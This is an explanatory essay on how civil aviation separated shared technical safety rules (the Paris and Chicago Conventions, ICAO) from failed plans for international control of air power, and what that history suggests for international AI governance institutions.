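# Separating safety standards from security control: civil aviation and international AI institutions

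## What is the difference between safety standards and security control?

Nearly every state accepts a common set of technical rules for international civil aviation, covering matters such as radio communication, airfield markings, the conduct of aircraft in flight and crew competence. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts these rules. It has 193 member states; 52 signed its founding treaty, the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, on 7 December 1944. The treaty requires each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other members issue, provided the requirements for them meet the common minimum standards. An airliner can therefore cross several borders in a day without having to qualify again in each state.

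Air forces are not under any such arrangement. The Convention applies only to civil aircraft, and Article 3 excludes aircraft in military, customs and police services as "state aircraft". Governments may not fly state aircraft over another member's territory without permission, and they must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own fleets. They do not answer to any international aviation authority for how many bombers they buy. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism* (2021) describes British and American proposals from the 1920s to the 1940s for a world organisation with its own air force, which was never created.

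Why did states accept common rules for flying and refuse common control of air power? And should governments that are now building institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) copy the division, with shared rules for technical safety and separate arrangements, or none, for strategic power? The main dates are these:

- 1910: European governments meet in Paris to write a treaty on air navigation and part without one.
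- 1919: The Paris Convention creates the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), a technical body.
- 1932: A world disarmament conference opens in Geneva.
- 1944: Governments sign the Chicago Convention.
- 1999: ICAO starts the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), its audits of how well states supervise aviation safety.
- 2026: Governments and AI companies issue declarations on the governance of advanced AI.

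### The AI systems in question

A modern AI model gets its abilities from training. The developer feeds it very large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model, or alter it with further training, without asking the developer. Some companies publish their weights, while others guard them closely.

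Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of the specialised chips that carry out this arithmetic. Developers measure the compute used to train a model by the total number of operations in its training. Chips are physical goods kept in large data centres, so an outsider can count them far more easily than copies of a file.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model of one year may be ordinary two years later, so any fixed legal definition is hard to keep current. Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to learn what such a model could do in the wrong hands. They give it tasks related to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen, and score the results. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers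 may have failed to draw the ability out.

### Safety standards and security control

A safety standard is a common technical rule meant to prevent accidental or unintended harm from a technology. Uniting Aviation, ICAO's news site, defines safety as a state in which the risks of flying are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", rather than eliminated. One familiar aviation standard is that when two aircraft converge, the one that has the other on its right gives way. Every state benefits when all pilots follow this rule, and no state becomes weaker by adopting it.

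AI has some early candidates for safety standards. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is non-binding guidance. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), its drafters recommend "circuit breakers and one-click control" so that people can stop a system in an extreme situation. An international rule requiring every frontier model to have such a mechanism would be a safety standard.

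Security control, or strategic control, means international limits on, or international ownership of, a capability that gives states a military or strategic advantage. In aviation, for example, plans made around the Geneva conference of 1932 would have had states hand their bombers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. For AI, a treaty could cap the computing power a state may use to train a model, or allow the largest training runs only in a facility that many states own together.

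Safety standards and security control differ in purpose and effect, though their technical content may be almost identical. The right-of-way rule governs how pilots fly, whereas the League plan would have decided who had the aircraft. Suppose governments agree on a threshold of training compute. The agreement is a safety standard if developers must fit a stop mechanism to every model above the threshold, and security control if nobody may train a model above it. Officials would count the same operations in both cases.

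### Aviation security is a third thing

In aviation, "security" also means protecting civil flights from hijacking, sabotage and similar acts. ICAO's *Annex 17 — Aviation Security* (2022) calls these "acts of unlawful interference" and includes measures on access to aircraft, cabin baggage, cargo and cyber threats. The AI counterpart is protecting models from attackers, for instance by preventing theft of their weights.

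Aviation security has little in common with security control, despite its name. ICAO first adopted aviation security rules in March 1974, and they are now among the ICAO treaty's 19 technical annexes, along with the safety rules. The security rules help a government protect its airliners from criminals but do not restrict its air force. When people say civil aviation succeeded because it excluded security, they can only mean strategic control, since ICAO has worked on protection against hijackers for half a century.

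Engineers and computer scientists usually have this protective meaning in mind when they contrast safety with security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so engineers with enough records can estimate how often a fault will occur, but attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million cases may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions, so security specialists plan for the worst case.

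Safety and security also overlap. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives the example of an automated car whose makers have an answer to every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that alters how the car perceives its surroundings. The makers' argument that the car is safe fails, even though it contained no error about accidents. The example supports the conclusion of Qi and colleagues that those who manage AI risk must deal with both safety and security. That conclusion does not settle the question about strategic control, because a rule can protect against both accidents and attackers without limiting what a government may build.

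### Dual use and verification

The line between safety standards and security control is hard to draw partly because some technologies are dual use, meaning fit for both civil and military purposes. According to Zaidi, the plans of the early 1930s called on states to give up their bombers, transfer their large airliners to an airline run by the League of Nations, and keep only light aircraft. Giving up only bombers would have left governments with large aircraft that could carry bombs.

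In AI, safety and security problems are mixed within the product itself. China's Framework 2.0 warns that terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training. The framework proposes keeping sensitive data from these fields out of training, which is difficult because much of the chemistry and biology behind weapons also underlies medicine.

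Verification means that someone other than the party that made a commitment checks whether it is being kept. In aviation, ICAO's auditors examine whether a state supervises its airlines properly. In AI, a government institute may run dangerous-capability evaluations on a company's model instead of relying on the company's own results. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

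The best-known verification system for a strategic technology is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (Dabetić and Janjić, 2023) describes the basic procedure, in which states keep records of their nuclear material and submit them to the agency, which has the right to inspect. Safeguards inspectors need much more intrusive powers than aviation auditors, who mostly look for neglect or lack of skill, because inspectors must also be able to detect material that a government is hiding on purpose.

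### One word in Chinese and Russian

English at least has separate words for safety and security. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. In Russian arms-control vocabulary, *bezopasnost* covers both the safety of a firing range and international security. Zhao, who teaches cyber security at Wuhan University, illustrates the problem with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse. Chinese translations of both names use *anquan*, so they don't show the change.

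Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, which already refers to the protection of people and premises, for security. The titles of laws and standards would stay the same. The proposal would distinguish accidents from attacks, but it would do less to distinguish safety standards from strategic control, because the Chinese for "national security" is *guojia anquan* and Zhao does not propose changing the legal vocabulary.

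The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators of AI documents already have to choose between them. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which the Chinese standards body TC260 issued before Framework 2.0, uses *anquan* both in its title and in a principle calling for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*. The English version has "safety" in the title and "security" in the principle. In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses only *anquan* where the English text has "AI safety and security".

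The extent of agreement behind the shared vocabulary is disputed. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticises foreign researchers who read the pledge as a sign of consensus on catastrophic risk. It points to Chinese standards, issued in the name of AI safety, that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories helped draft the standards.

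That is good evidence that *anquan* includes political control of content, but weaker evidence that the companies' concern about catastrophe is empty, since the word can cover both. Sheehan and Singer found that the later Framework 2.0 includes loss of human control over AI and weapons of mass destruction among its risks. They also note that *anquan* covers everything from these extreme risks to the cybersecurity of models and the policing of sensitive topics.

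Chinese and Russian each use one word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost* respectively, for both safety and security, which can cause misunderstandings in negotiations. Two governments may promise in good faith to cooperate on "AI safety" when one is thinking of accidents and the other also of censorship. A proposal to separate safety from security, translated word for word, would use the same word for both, so a Chinese or Russian delegation may reasonably wonder what the other side wants to leave out.

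Nuclear negotiators have dealt for decades with languages that don't distinguish safety from security. *Lost in Translation* (Donnelly, Hazel and colleagues, 2020) reports that four of the six official UN languages have a single word for both, and that international meetings on nuclear security often come to a halt over it. Russian translators tried adding an adjective to the shared word, writing "physical nuclear *bezopasnost*" for nuclear security. An outsider can't tell from this phrase that it concerns malicious acts, and it draws attention to guards and gates and away from dishonest employees.

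Having separate words for safety and security doesn't prevent confusion unless everyone uses them the same way. Homan, Rane and colleagues (2023), in *The Language of Nuclear Security*, found that Turkey's atomic energy authority used *güvenlik* for safety and *emniyet* for security, while the foreign and defence ministries did the reverse.

Donnelly and colleagues recommend that drafters avoid the bare word "security" where they can and use a more specific phrase, such as "protection against malicious acts". ICAO's Annex 17, which exists in six languages, including Chinese and Russian, has a specific subtitle, "Safeguarding International Civil Aviation against Acts of Unlawful Interference". An AI agreement could likewise name what it covers, such as a stop mechanism, the theft of model weights or a ceiling on training compute.

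## How did sovereignty over airspace make common technical rules possible?

Sovereignty over airspace is a state's legal right to decide who may fly above its territory and on what conditions. In 1910 European governments drafted common technical rules for aircraft without agreeing that such a right existed, and the draft never became a treaty. A new convention in 1919 recognised the right in its opening article and then set out technical rules.

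### Free air or sovereign air

Lawyers who wrote about balloons and early aeroplanes could treat the air like the open sea, where ships of every nation may sail, or like land, where a government controls its border. The French jurist Paul Fauchille argued that the air was free, and that a state had only the rights over it that it needed for its own preservation. In his view, a state could stop a foreign balloonist from spying on its forts, for example, but had no general right to keep foreigners out. His opponents held that a state's sovereignty over its soil extended to the air above. Some of them would still have granted foreign aircraft "innocent passage", the right of peaceful crossing that foreign ships have in coastal waters.

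The dispute soon had practical consequences. ICAO's *The Paris Convention of 1910* describes allegations that at least ten German balloons crossed the French border and landed in 1908, carrying more than 26 aviators, most of them German officers. France wanted to avoid a confrontation, so it invited other European governments to Paris to agree on rules. Delegates of nineteen states met from 18 May to 29 June 1910 and drafted a convention of 55 articles, with three annexes on registration marks, aircraft characteristics and air traffic rules.

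The delegates could not agree on how a state should treat foreign aircraft. Germany, supported by several other nations, held that the air was free to all. Britain had announced before the conference that no rule should limit a state's right to set conditions for flights above its territory. The delegates adjourned without a treaty, and in December The Spectator's *The Laws of the Air* (1910) reported that the adjournment was indefinite. In the magazine's view, two or three governments "took fright" at the size of the problems, which included strategy, national defence and customs.

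Accounts differ on how much legal theory contributed to the failure. A secret report for the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on military planning, attributed the failure to the difference of principle, although the talks had formally broken down over details of how to admit foreign aircraft. ICAO rejects the usual explanation, that the delegates could not agree on the legal status of airspace, and calls the real causes political. In both accounts, the obstacle was the admission of foreign aircraft. A duty to admit German airships on the same terms as British ones would have worried defence planners in London whichever legal theory the lawyers preferred.

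The British report was not neutral. It supported a law that would put sovereignty into practice, in the hope that a bill would show other governments Britain's resolve and encourage smaller states to resist pressure to accept free air. In 1911 Parliament passed the Aerial Navigation Act, which gave the government power to close British airspace to foreign aircraft. Many other European countries adopted similar laws.

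### The war and the Paris Convention of 1919

The argument ended in 1914, when governments closed their air and land frontiers for security reasons. According to *Economic Regulation of Air Transport*, an article in an American law journal, both warring and neutral states then accepted that a state had sole sovereignty over the air above it. The Allied governments made this principle Article 1 of the Paris Convention, formally the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919), under which "every Power has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its territory".

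Later articles limited this right. In peacetime a member had to allow the civil aircraft of other members innocent passage. It could ban flights over particular areas for military reasons or public safety, but the original text required it to keep its own private aircraft out as well. Military aircraft needed special authorisation to enter another member's airspace, and in war every state regained its freedom of action. The convention also obliged members to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews, and it set up ICAN to keep the technical annexes up to date.

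Most of the technical content of the 1919 convention was not new. ICAO finds remarkable similarities between it and the failed draft of 1910, down to the wording of articles and annexes. Experts had therefore written usable rules nine years before governments were willing to sign them. Governments signed once they had agreed that each would control its own airspace.

The comparison supports the view that the dispute over sovereignty had delayed the technical rules, but other things had also changed by 1919. Germany, the leading advocate of free air in 1910, did not help draft the 1919 convention. During the war, France, Britain, Italy and the United States had set up a joint committee to standardise aircraft and engines, so their officials already had experience of common rules.

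States agreed on sovereignty before they agreed on a single set of rules. The United States never ratified the Paris Convention, and in 1928 governments of the Americas signed a separate convention in Havana. Its first article has almost the same wording on sovereignty as the Paris Convention.

### Four plans at Chicago

By 1944 governments generally accepted that states had sovereignty over their airspace, but they disagreed about how much of it to give up in order to run international airlines. On 1 November the United States opened a conference in Chicago, with delegates from more than fifty nations. The Soviet Union stayed away. The United States had almost all the transport aircraft, because Britain had concentrated its wartime production on fighters and bombers. Free competition between airlines would therefore favour American companies, at least at first.

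Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority should own the aircraft on the world's main long-distance routes and operate them on behalf of all nations, while each state kept control of its domestic services. Arthur Drakeford, the Australian minister, said that the authority should be part of the planned world security organisation, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Aviation Conference* (1944). Daniel Sullivan of New Zealand argued that international ownership would also guard against the misuse of aircraft. The Grey River Argus's *N.Z.-Australian Proposal* (1944) quotes his prediction that competition in aviation "will yet be the cause of another war".

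The plan thus combined industry regulation with a degree of security control. In a September 1944 cable, which Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published as *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), the Australian government wanted an understanding among the great nations partly as "a security measure against the possible misuse of civil air fleets". The cable also lists the United States, the Soviet Union and apparently China as opponents of the authority, so Australian ministers knew before the conference that they would probably lose.

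Supporters of international ownership lost on 8 November, when the committee passed a Brazilian amendment that endorsed it as an objective but called its adoption premature. The French delegate, whose government had itself proposed international control in 1932, then asked for a trial on one main route, but the chairman ruled the request out of order.

Accounts of the vote differ. Drakeford (1944), in *Drakeford to Forde*, told his government that France and Afghanistan had supported the plan and that a number of states had dissented from the amendment. The *N.Z.-Australian Proposal* report, which relies on the *New York Times*, says that only Australia and New Zealand voted against the amendment. Drakeford had a reason to make the defeat look narrower, but the committee voted by voice, so neither account is based on a count of votes.

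Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation, praised the ideal but said "the instrument is still not fashioned" to which nations could entrust so much. The day before the vote, the Southland Times, a New Zealand newspaper, had already called the plan a lost cause in its editorial *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944). The great powers had recently planned the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks on the basis of national sovereignty. The editorial argued that civil aviation had become inseparable from defence, so governments that would not surrender sovereignty over security would not surrender it over airlines. It also noted that the two countries behind the proposal had little air power and the most to gain from central control.

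The Canadian and British plans left airlines in national hands but gave an international authority power over their business. The Canadian plan would have the authority allocate routes, review fares and decide how often airlines could fly, within fixed formulas. The British plan gave the authority more discretion. Clarence Howe, the head of the Canadian delegation, warned that without such an authority a few companies or countries might dominate the world's airways.

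The United States wanted an authority with power over technical matters and an advisory role in economic ones. Berle based his case for open competition on sovereignty, which he said governments must not think of "alienating or qualifying". He argued that friendly states should use their sovereign right to grant one another passage without discrimination, because otherwise small nations might face an air blockade even in peacetime.

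He accepted some limits on competition. Each state could reserve domestic traffic for its own airlines, and governments could discuss minimum fares to prevent subsidised price wars. He also offered to sell American transport aircraft, on equal terms, to any country that accepted the principle of friendly passage. None of this addressed Britain's main worry, that American airlines would take most of the traffic before other countries had rebuilt their fleets.

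### The compromise

The delegates described what airlines might do abroad as five "freedoms of the air". Each is a permission that one state can give to the airlines of another:

1. to fly across its territory without landing;
2. to land there for fuel or repairs, without taking on or setting down traffic;
3. to bring passengers and cargo from the airline's home country;
4. to carry passengers and cargo back to the home country;
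5. to pick up and set down traffic at points along a longer route.

Most of the dispute concerned the fifth freedom. The American Historical Association gives the example of a flight from New York to Calcutta. Without the fifth freedom, the airline could not refill seats when passengers got off along the way. Before the war, long routes had often needed heavy subsidies for this reason. The American and British delegations agreed that some limit should protect local airlines along the route but could not agree on a formula.

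From 12 to 20 November the Americans, British and Canadians negotiated in closed meetings. According to ICAO, their joint draft gave the new authority no power to allocate routes or, in general, to set fares, but left open who would decide the number of flights. On 21 November President Roosevelt told Churchill that the conference was at an impasse. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's (1944) summary of his reply, Churchill blamed new American proposals and wrote that, if the Americans could not confirm an earlier agreement, the delegates should settle what they had in common and postpone the rest.

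The United States then proposed moving the freedoms into separate, optional agreements. By June 1947, 36 states had accepted the agreement on the first two freedoms. The agreement on all five never had more than 17 members, and the United States left it in July 1947. States signed the Chicago Convention without the disputed economic articles.

Meanwhile, a separate committee drafted the technical rules. Its work on airworthiness, air traffic control and related subjects fills 188 pages of the conference proceedings. Berle had told the delegates that few people objected to a world body with power over such standards, since a pilot landing in any country needed to recognise the signals. In his cable about the vote on international ownership, Drakeford also reported that the technical work was going particularly well.

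### What each state kept

The United Nations' official text of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948) shows how much control governments kept. Article 1 repeats the 1919 sovereignty formula almost word for word. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, so the common technical rules do not apply to air forces.

Under Article 6, which covers traffic rights, no airline may operate a scheduled international service over or into a member's territory without that member's permission. Article 5 lets non-scheduled flights enter or cross without prior permission if they observe the Convention's other terms, though the state they are flying over may order them to land.

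Other articles protect military interests directly. A state may close particular areas to foreign aircraft for reasons of "military necessity or public safety", as long as it treats its own international airlines the same way and keeps the areas to a reasonable size. In an emergency it may temporarily close its whole territory to the aircraft of all other states. It may also forbid foreign aircraft to use cameras over its territory, and they may not carry munitions of war there without its permission.

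Under Article 89, the Convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of belligerent or neutral states in wartime, or of a state that declares a national emergency and notifies ICAO's Council, the organisation's governing body. Governments could therefore accept the peacetime rules without giving up any military option in a crisis.

A few provisions still partly reflect the defeated plans. Article 55 permits the Council to study international ownership of trunk routes, and Article 77 permits states to form joint airlines. Article 64 allows ICAO to make arrangements with a world peace organisation on air matters "directly affecting world security". None of them obliges a state to hand over an aircraft or a route.

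### Why states could accept the technical rules

These articles suggest why governments that guarded their airspace so closely could still agree on common standards. The argument has five steps:

1. A state that accepts the technical rules does not thereby admit any foreign airline, because Article 6 leaves scheduled services to a separate decision.
2. The rules do not restrict its air force, and in war they do not tie its hands.
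3. Acceptance therefore carries little strategic risk. The main cost is the expense of equipping airports and supervising airlines, and a state that finds a standard impracticable may notify ICAO of a difference under Article 38.
4. Failure to meet the standards has a price abroad. Under Article 33 other members need not recognise certificates issued below the common minimum. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard must carry a list of its failings, and it may not fly internationally without the permission of each state it enters.
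5. A state that wants its airlines to fly abroad thus has good reason to meet the standards, and the reason becomes stronger as more destinations apply them.

A state can safely accept common technical rules because it keeps the power to exclude foreign aircraft from its airspace. It also has reason to follow the rules, because other states can turn away its aircraft if it ignores them. This pressure is weaker on a country without an international airline, but such a country may still want foreign airlines to land at its airports, and they have reason to avoid airports they consider unsafe.

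Common rules could also have been made without state sovereignty over the air. Ships already followed common rules for avoiding collisions on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, and aircraft would have needed similar rules if the air had been free, as Fauchille proposed.

The Chicago Convention is strictest over the high seas, where Article 12 directly applies the rules of flight established under the Convention. Over its own territory, a state must keep its regulations uniform with those rules only "to the greatest possible extent". Pilots would benefit from a common right-of-way rule whether or not states had sovereignty over their airspace. Sovereignty mattered because governments that feared foreign aircraft would not join a system that took away their right to refuse entry.

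### Why sovereignty did not produce economic rules

The Chicago conference did not settle routes, fares or the number of flights, so sovereignty alone was not enough to bring about agreement. On these matters, the right to refuse entry made agreement harder because it turned landing rights into something to bargain with. Each government had to negotiate separately with every country its airlines wanted to reach.

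The British Embassy (1945) told the US State Department in July that bilateral agreements were the only alternative until governments could agree on a general convention. Britain wanted these agreements to fix capacity, the amount of transport airlines offer on a route, and to divide it fairly between the countries concerned.

The two governments met in Bermuda from 15 January to 11 February 1946. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American chairman said the two main problems were how far to control fares and traffic, and whether civil airlines could use American military bases on British territory.

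The Bermuda agreement promises the airlines of both countries a "fair and equal opportunity" to compete, without fixing capacity in advance. It also requires their services to be closely related to public demand (FCDO, 1946).

Each government presented the result as a success for its own position. A British minister told the House of Commons that a review after the fact was the best way to keep capacity in line with traffic (Hansard, 1946). President Truman said there would be no control of frequencies or of fifth-freedom rights (Truman Library, 1946). The two descriptions are compatible if "control" means a limit set in advance, since the governments could still object later to an airline that offered far more seats than the traffic justified.

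Governments tried three more times in the next few years to write a general agreement on commercial rights, and failed each time. Sovereignty still allowed them to open their markets, but they did so mostly through bilateral agreements. From 1992 the United States offered other countries "open skies" agreements, which remove nearly all limits on routes and flights between the two partners, and by 2019 it had concluded more than 125.

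Each state had the same sovereignty in technical matters as in economic ones, so sovereignty alone cannot explain why the technical negotiations succeeded and the economic ones failed. The interests at stake were different. Every country gains when all pilots use the same signals, but when an American airline sells a seat between London and Calcutta, a British airline may lose the passenger, so any rule for sharing the traffic creates winners and losers.

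The United States had most of the world's transport aircraft, so it had little reason to let an international authority ration flights but strong reason to support technical rules that would let its aircraft land almost anywhere.

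## Why did every plan to put air power under international control fail?

While ICAN's experts wrote common technical rules, governments and campaigners tried three times to limit or share air power. After the First World War the Allies imposed limits on Germany, but German firms evaded them until the Allies dropped most of them in 1926. From 1932 to 1934 a disarmament conference at Geneva discussed placing large aircraft under the League of Nations. British campaigners meanwhile wanted an international air force. The United Nations Charter of 1945 provided for a weaker version, which was never created.

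Every plan had to deal with the ease of converting civil aircraft into military ones. Between the wars, airliners and bombers needed much the same engines, range and lifting power.

### Germany under Allied control, 1919 to 1926

The Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty between Germany and the Allies, left Germany without an air force. According to ADL, a German association of aviation historians, Germany had three months to surrender or destroy its military aircraft, and for six months it could not build or import aircraft of any kind. The treaty did not forbid civil flying, so the Allies eventually had to say which aircraft were civil.

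Allied inspectors, organised as the Inter-Allied Aeronautical Commission of Control, checked compliance. According to the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, Germany had to give them lists of all its air personnel, aircraft (including those under construction), aviation factories and landing grounds. It also had to pay more than three million gold marks for the Commission and the smaller committee that replaced it.

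Germany was slow to comply with the air clauses. In April 1920, an MP asked in the House of Commons about a report by the Commission's head, Air Commodore Masterman, who wanted the Allies to enforce the clauses immediately. The MP said that Germany should by then have handed over 12,000 aeroplanes (Hansard, 1920).

Vocke's history of German aircraft registration, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (1981), describes how firms deceived the inspectors. They cut the Commission's approval stamps out of damaged aircraft and fitted them into better ones of the same type. They also replaced engine numbers with false ones. During inspections, the approved aircraft stood in front of the hangars while newer ones were next door, and some firms hid spare engines behind false walls. Vocke sympathises with the German airmen, but he takes some of these details from the Commission's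 final report.

Military aircraft were also converted to civil use. Of the 135 civil aircraft in Germany that had the Commission's approval in March 1921, 122 were former military machines.

The six-month building ban should have ended in July 1920, but the Allies extended it. German manufacturers kept building, arguing that the Commission had already approved certain types as civil. In February 1922 the Commission counted 190 aircraft built or under construction in breach of the ban. About 100 were Junkers F 13s, a small passenger aircraft. The two sides agreed that Germany would surrender a quarter of the aircraft and keep the rest locked up until the ban ended. Many of the F 13s had already left for the United States, the Netherlands, Colombia and elsewhere, so the Allies had trouble collecting their share.

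The Allies made more progress by threatening Germany. In January 1921 they demanded, among other things, that Germany accept whatever definition of a military aircraft they later drew up. Germany refused. In May, during a wider dispute over reparations, the Allies threatened to occupy the whole Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the German government gave way. A law of 29 June 1921 then banned the building and import of aircraft indefinitely.

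### The Nine Rules

The Allies delivered their definitions on 14 April 1922, and on 5 May they let Germany build civil aircraft again. The definitions became known as the Nine Rules. *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from July 1922, gives the limits as the French under-secretary for air, Laurent Eynac, explained them. An aeroplane counted as military, and Germany could not have it, if it could do any of the following:

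- fly without a pilot, or take military fittings;
- climb to 4,000 metres;
- fly at 170 kilometres an hour;
- carry a load of more than 600 kilograms;
- carry more fuel than a fixed maximum.

Rigid airships could have a volume of up to 30,000 cubic metres, and other types had a lower limit. The last two rules, on verification, required Germany to declare its aviation factories and register all aircraft, pilots and pupil pilots, and limited its stock of spare engines to what its civil aircraft needed.

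Speed and height help a warplane escape pursuit, while load and fuel determine how many bombs it can carry and how far. Airlines want the same qualities for passengers and freight, so the rules held back the best civil aircraft too. The four-engined Staaken E 4/20, completed in September 1920, could carry 12 to 18 passengers at more than 200 kilometres an hour. According to Vocke, the best fighters of that year were hardly faster. The Staaken's makers had to scrap it in November 1922 because the Allies applied the rules to existing aircraft too.

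The German aircraft industry protested. In *German Aircraft*, another newspaper report from July 1922, the director of the manufacturers' association said there was not yet a sharp distinction between military and civil aircraft. He also argued that the rules made flying more dangerous. The airlines' association advised that an aircraft should need only two-thirds of its engine power for cross-country flight, leaving the pilot a reserve for bad weather, and a limit on power reduced that reserve.

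He was speaking for an industry that was losing money, and a designer could have kept the reserve by building a lighter or slower aircraft. But he was right that a rule meant to make aircraft useless in war could also work against a rule meant to prevent accidents.

A small Allied Committee of Guarantee replaced the Commission and examined each design before construction began. German firms avoided this check by building abroad, with financial encouragement from their government, which wanted to preserve their expertise. Dornier went to Switzerland and Italy, Heinkel to Sweden, and Junkers to Russia and Sweden. Eynac admitted that German construction in neighbouring countries was "a delicate point". He relied on the treaty's ban on importing and exporting military aircraft, but the ban was of little use when foreign owners called their aircraft civil.

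By the mid-1920s ordinary airliners were exceeding the limits. In 1924 Junkers developed the three-engined G 24, but the only version that could cover its costs broke the rules. According to Vocke, the company described it to the Committee as a weaker aircraft, the G 23, and applied for approval of several engine combinations. In 1925 the powerful version flew German routes under Swiss and Swedish registration, with a Junkers branch in Malmö as the nominal owner of the Swedish-registered aircraft. Junkers's airline then held a public ceremony to name one of these *Dresden*. The German transport ministry, fearing trouble with the Allies, reprimanded the company, and the aircraft was renamed *Diana*.

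In June 1925 the Allies confirmed that the rules still applied, but they gave them up less than a year later. Vocke attributes the change partly to better relations between France and Germany. Germany also had leverage, because it could refuse foreign airlines the use of its airfields. *An Air-Service Question*, a Reuters report from April 1926, shows that the negotiators were discussing air routes and the aircraft rules together. An agreement in May ended the limits on civil aircraft but kept the ban on warplanes. Within days of the agreement taking effect, a German-registered G 24 opened a service from Berlin to Paris.

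Germany trained military pilots in the Soviet Union, out of reach of the inspectors. Later its civil aircraft register grew as the Nazi government trained crews for an air force it had not yet announced. Vocke estimates about 180 new registrations in 1932, 510 in 1933 and more than 580 in the first three months of 1934.

### Rules for bombing

Governments also tried to restrict how air forces fought. A commission of jurists met at The Hague in December 1922 to revise the laws of war, and the American government prepared a set of air rules for it. Army officers drafted these rules after consulting the navy and the diplomats, and the US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1923* include the letter that accompanied the draft. The rules that the jurists completed in 1923 prohibited bombing intended to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on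 military objectives. No government ratified them, and they would not have limited how many bombers a state could build.

### The French plan at Geneva

The French delegation published a plan as soon as the disarmament conference opened in February 1932. It is often called the Tardieu Plan, after André Tardieu, the French war minister. Its text is in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932).

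The plan sorted military aircraft by empty weight. States would hand the heaviest bombers to an international air force under the League. They could keep medium-weight aircraft only if they promised to lend them to the League for joint action against an aggressor, and the League could inspect these aircraft at any time. The lightest aircraft would remain under national control. A state that suffered an air attack could immediately use all its aircraft, including those promised to the League, as long as it notified the League.

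All this depended on dealing with civil aircraft. In April the French set out their approach in a document published as the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). It starts from the premise that arming a civil machine is "sufficient to convert it into a military machine". States would therefore not reduce their air forces while a neighbour's airline was growing, for fear of falling behind. Limiting airliners directly would solve this problem but hold back a useful means of transport, so the French proposed to take large airliners out of national hands.

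Under the French proposal, governments would forbid their citizens to build, own or use any civil aeroplane above a certain empty weight, or any airship above a certain volume. The French left the figures blank and noted in a footnote that a limit on engine power might also be necessary. Only new bodies called International Air Transport Unions could own aircraft above the limits, and all European countries would have to belong to the same union.

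Each union would have an assembly of all its member states, a council to study routes and award concessions, and a managing committee to supervise the work. International companies would run the services, with pilots and directors from different member countries. The union would divide its orders for new aircraft among national industries according to their capacity. A state could have an unprofitable line to an important colony if it covered the loss, but it could not use the line to build up a fleet fit for war.

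The League would have a permanent right to requisition any of the unions' aircraft. Member states would promise not to requisition or capture them and to help the League whenever it used its right. But the aircraft would still land every day at airfields owned by national governments, and a government might seize them there without warning.

The unions would also have written airworthiness rules and issued certificates and crew licences. The French plan thus gave one institution both the safety standards that ICAN was already writing and security control over large aircraft. The memorandum argued that this merely extended principles that ICAN's members already applied every day and left states' essential sovereign rights untouched. This was a considerable overstatement, because ICAN had never asked any state to hand over an aircraft.

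In February, the French government was franker about what the plan required. It listed compulsory arbitration, a definition of the aggressor, a guarantee that the international authority would decide quickly, and international supervision of every arms agreement. Without such measures, it wrote, the proposals would be "ineffective and even unthinkable". Britain and the United States were unwilling to promise military help to continental Europe, so these conditions made agreement unlikely from the start.

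### British and American objections

The conference adopted a resolution on bombing on 23 July 1932. According to *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932), by the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga, governments had accepted an absolute ban on air attacks against civilians. They had also accepted the abolition of all bombing from the air, but only if they could agree on measures to make the abolition effective, including international control of the larger civil aircraft.

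Madariaga thought the ban on attacking civilians would remain "purely theoretical" without further limits on bombing. The technical experts had not agreed on which aircraft were offensive. A sub-committee had drafted rules for civil aviation but had postponed the questions of supervision and the international regime for large aircraft.

In February 1933 Britain proposed abolishing military aviation and putting civil aviation under international control. *Regulation of Aviation* (Taranaki Daily News, 1933) reports that the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, found such control neither feasible nor desirable for the United States because of its geographical position. The objection had some force, since an airliner from Cologne could reach Paris in a few hours but one from Chicago could not reach any European capital. American airlines would have had to accept foreign control to remove a danger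 that existed mainly among Europeans. But if the largest countries stayed outside, their aircraft industries would go on developing large machines that the European unions could not control.

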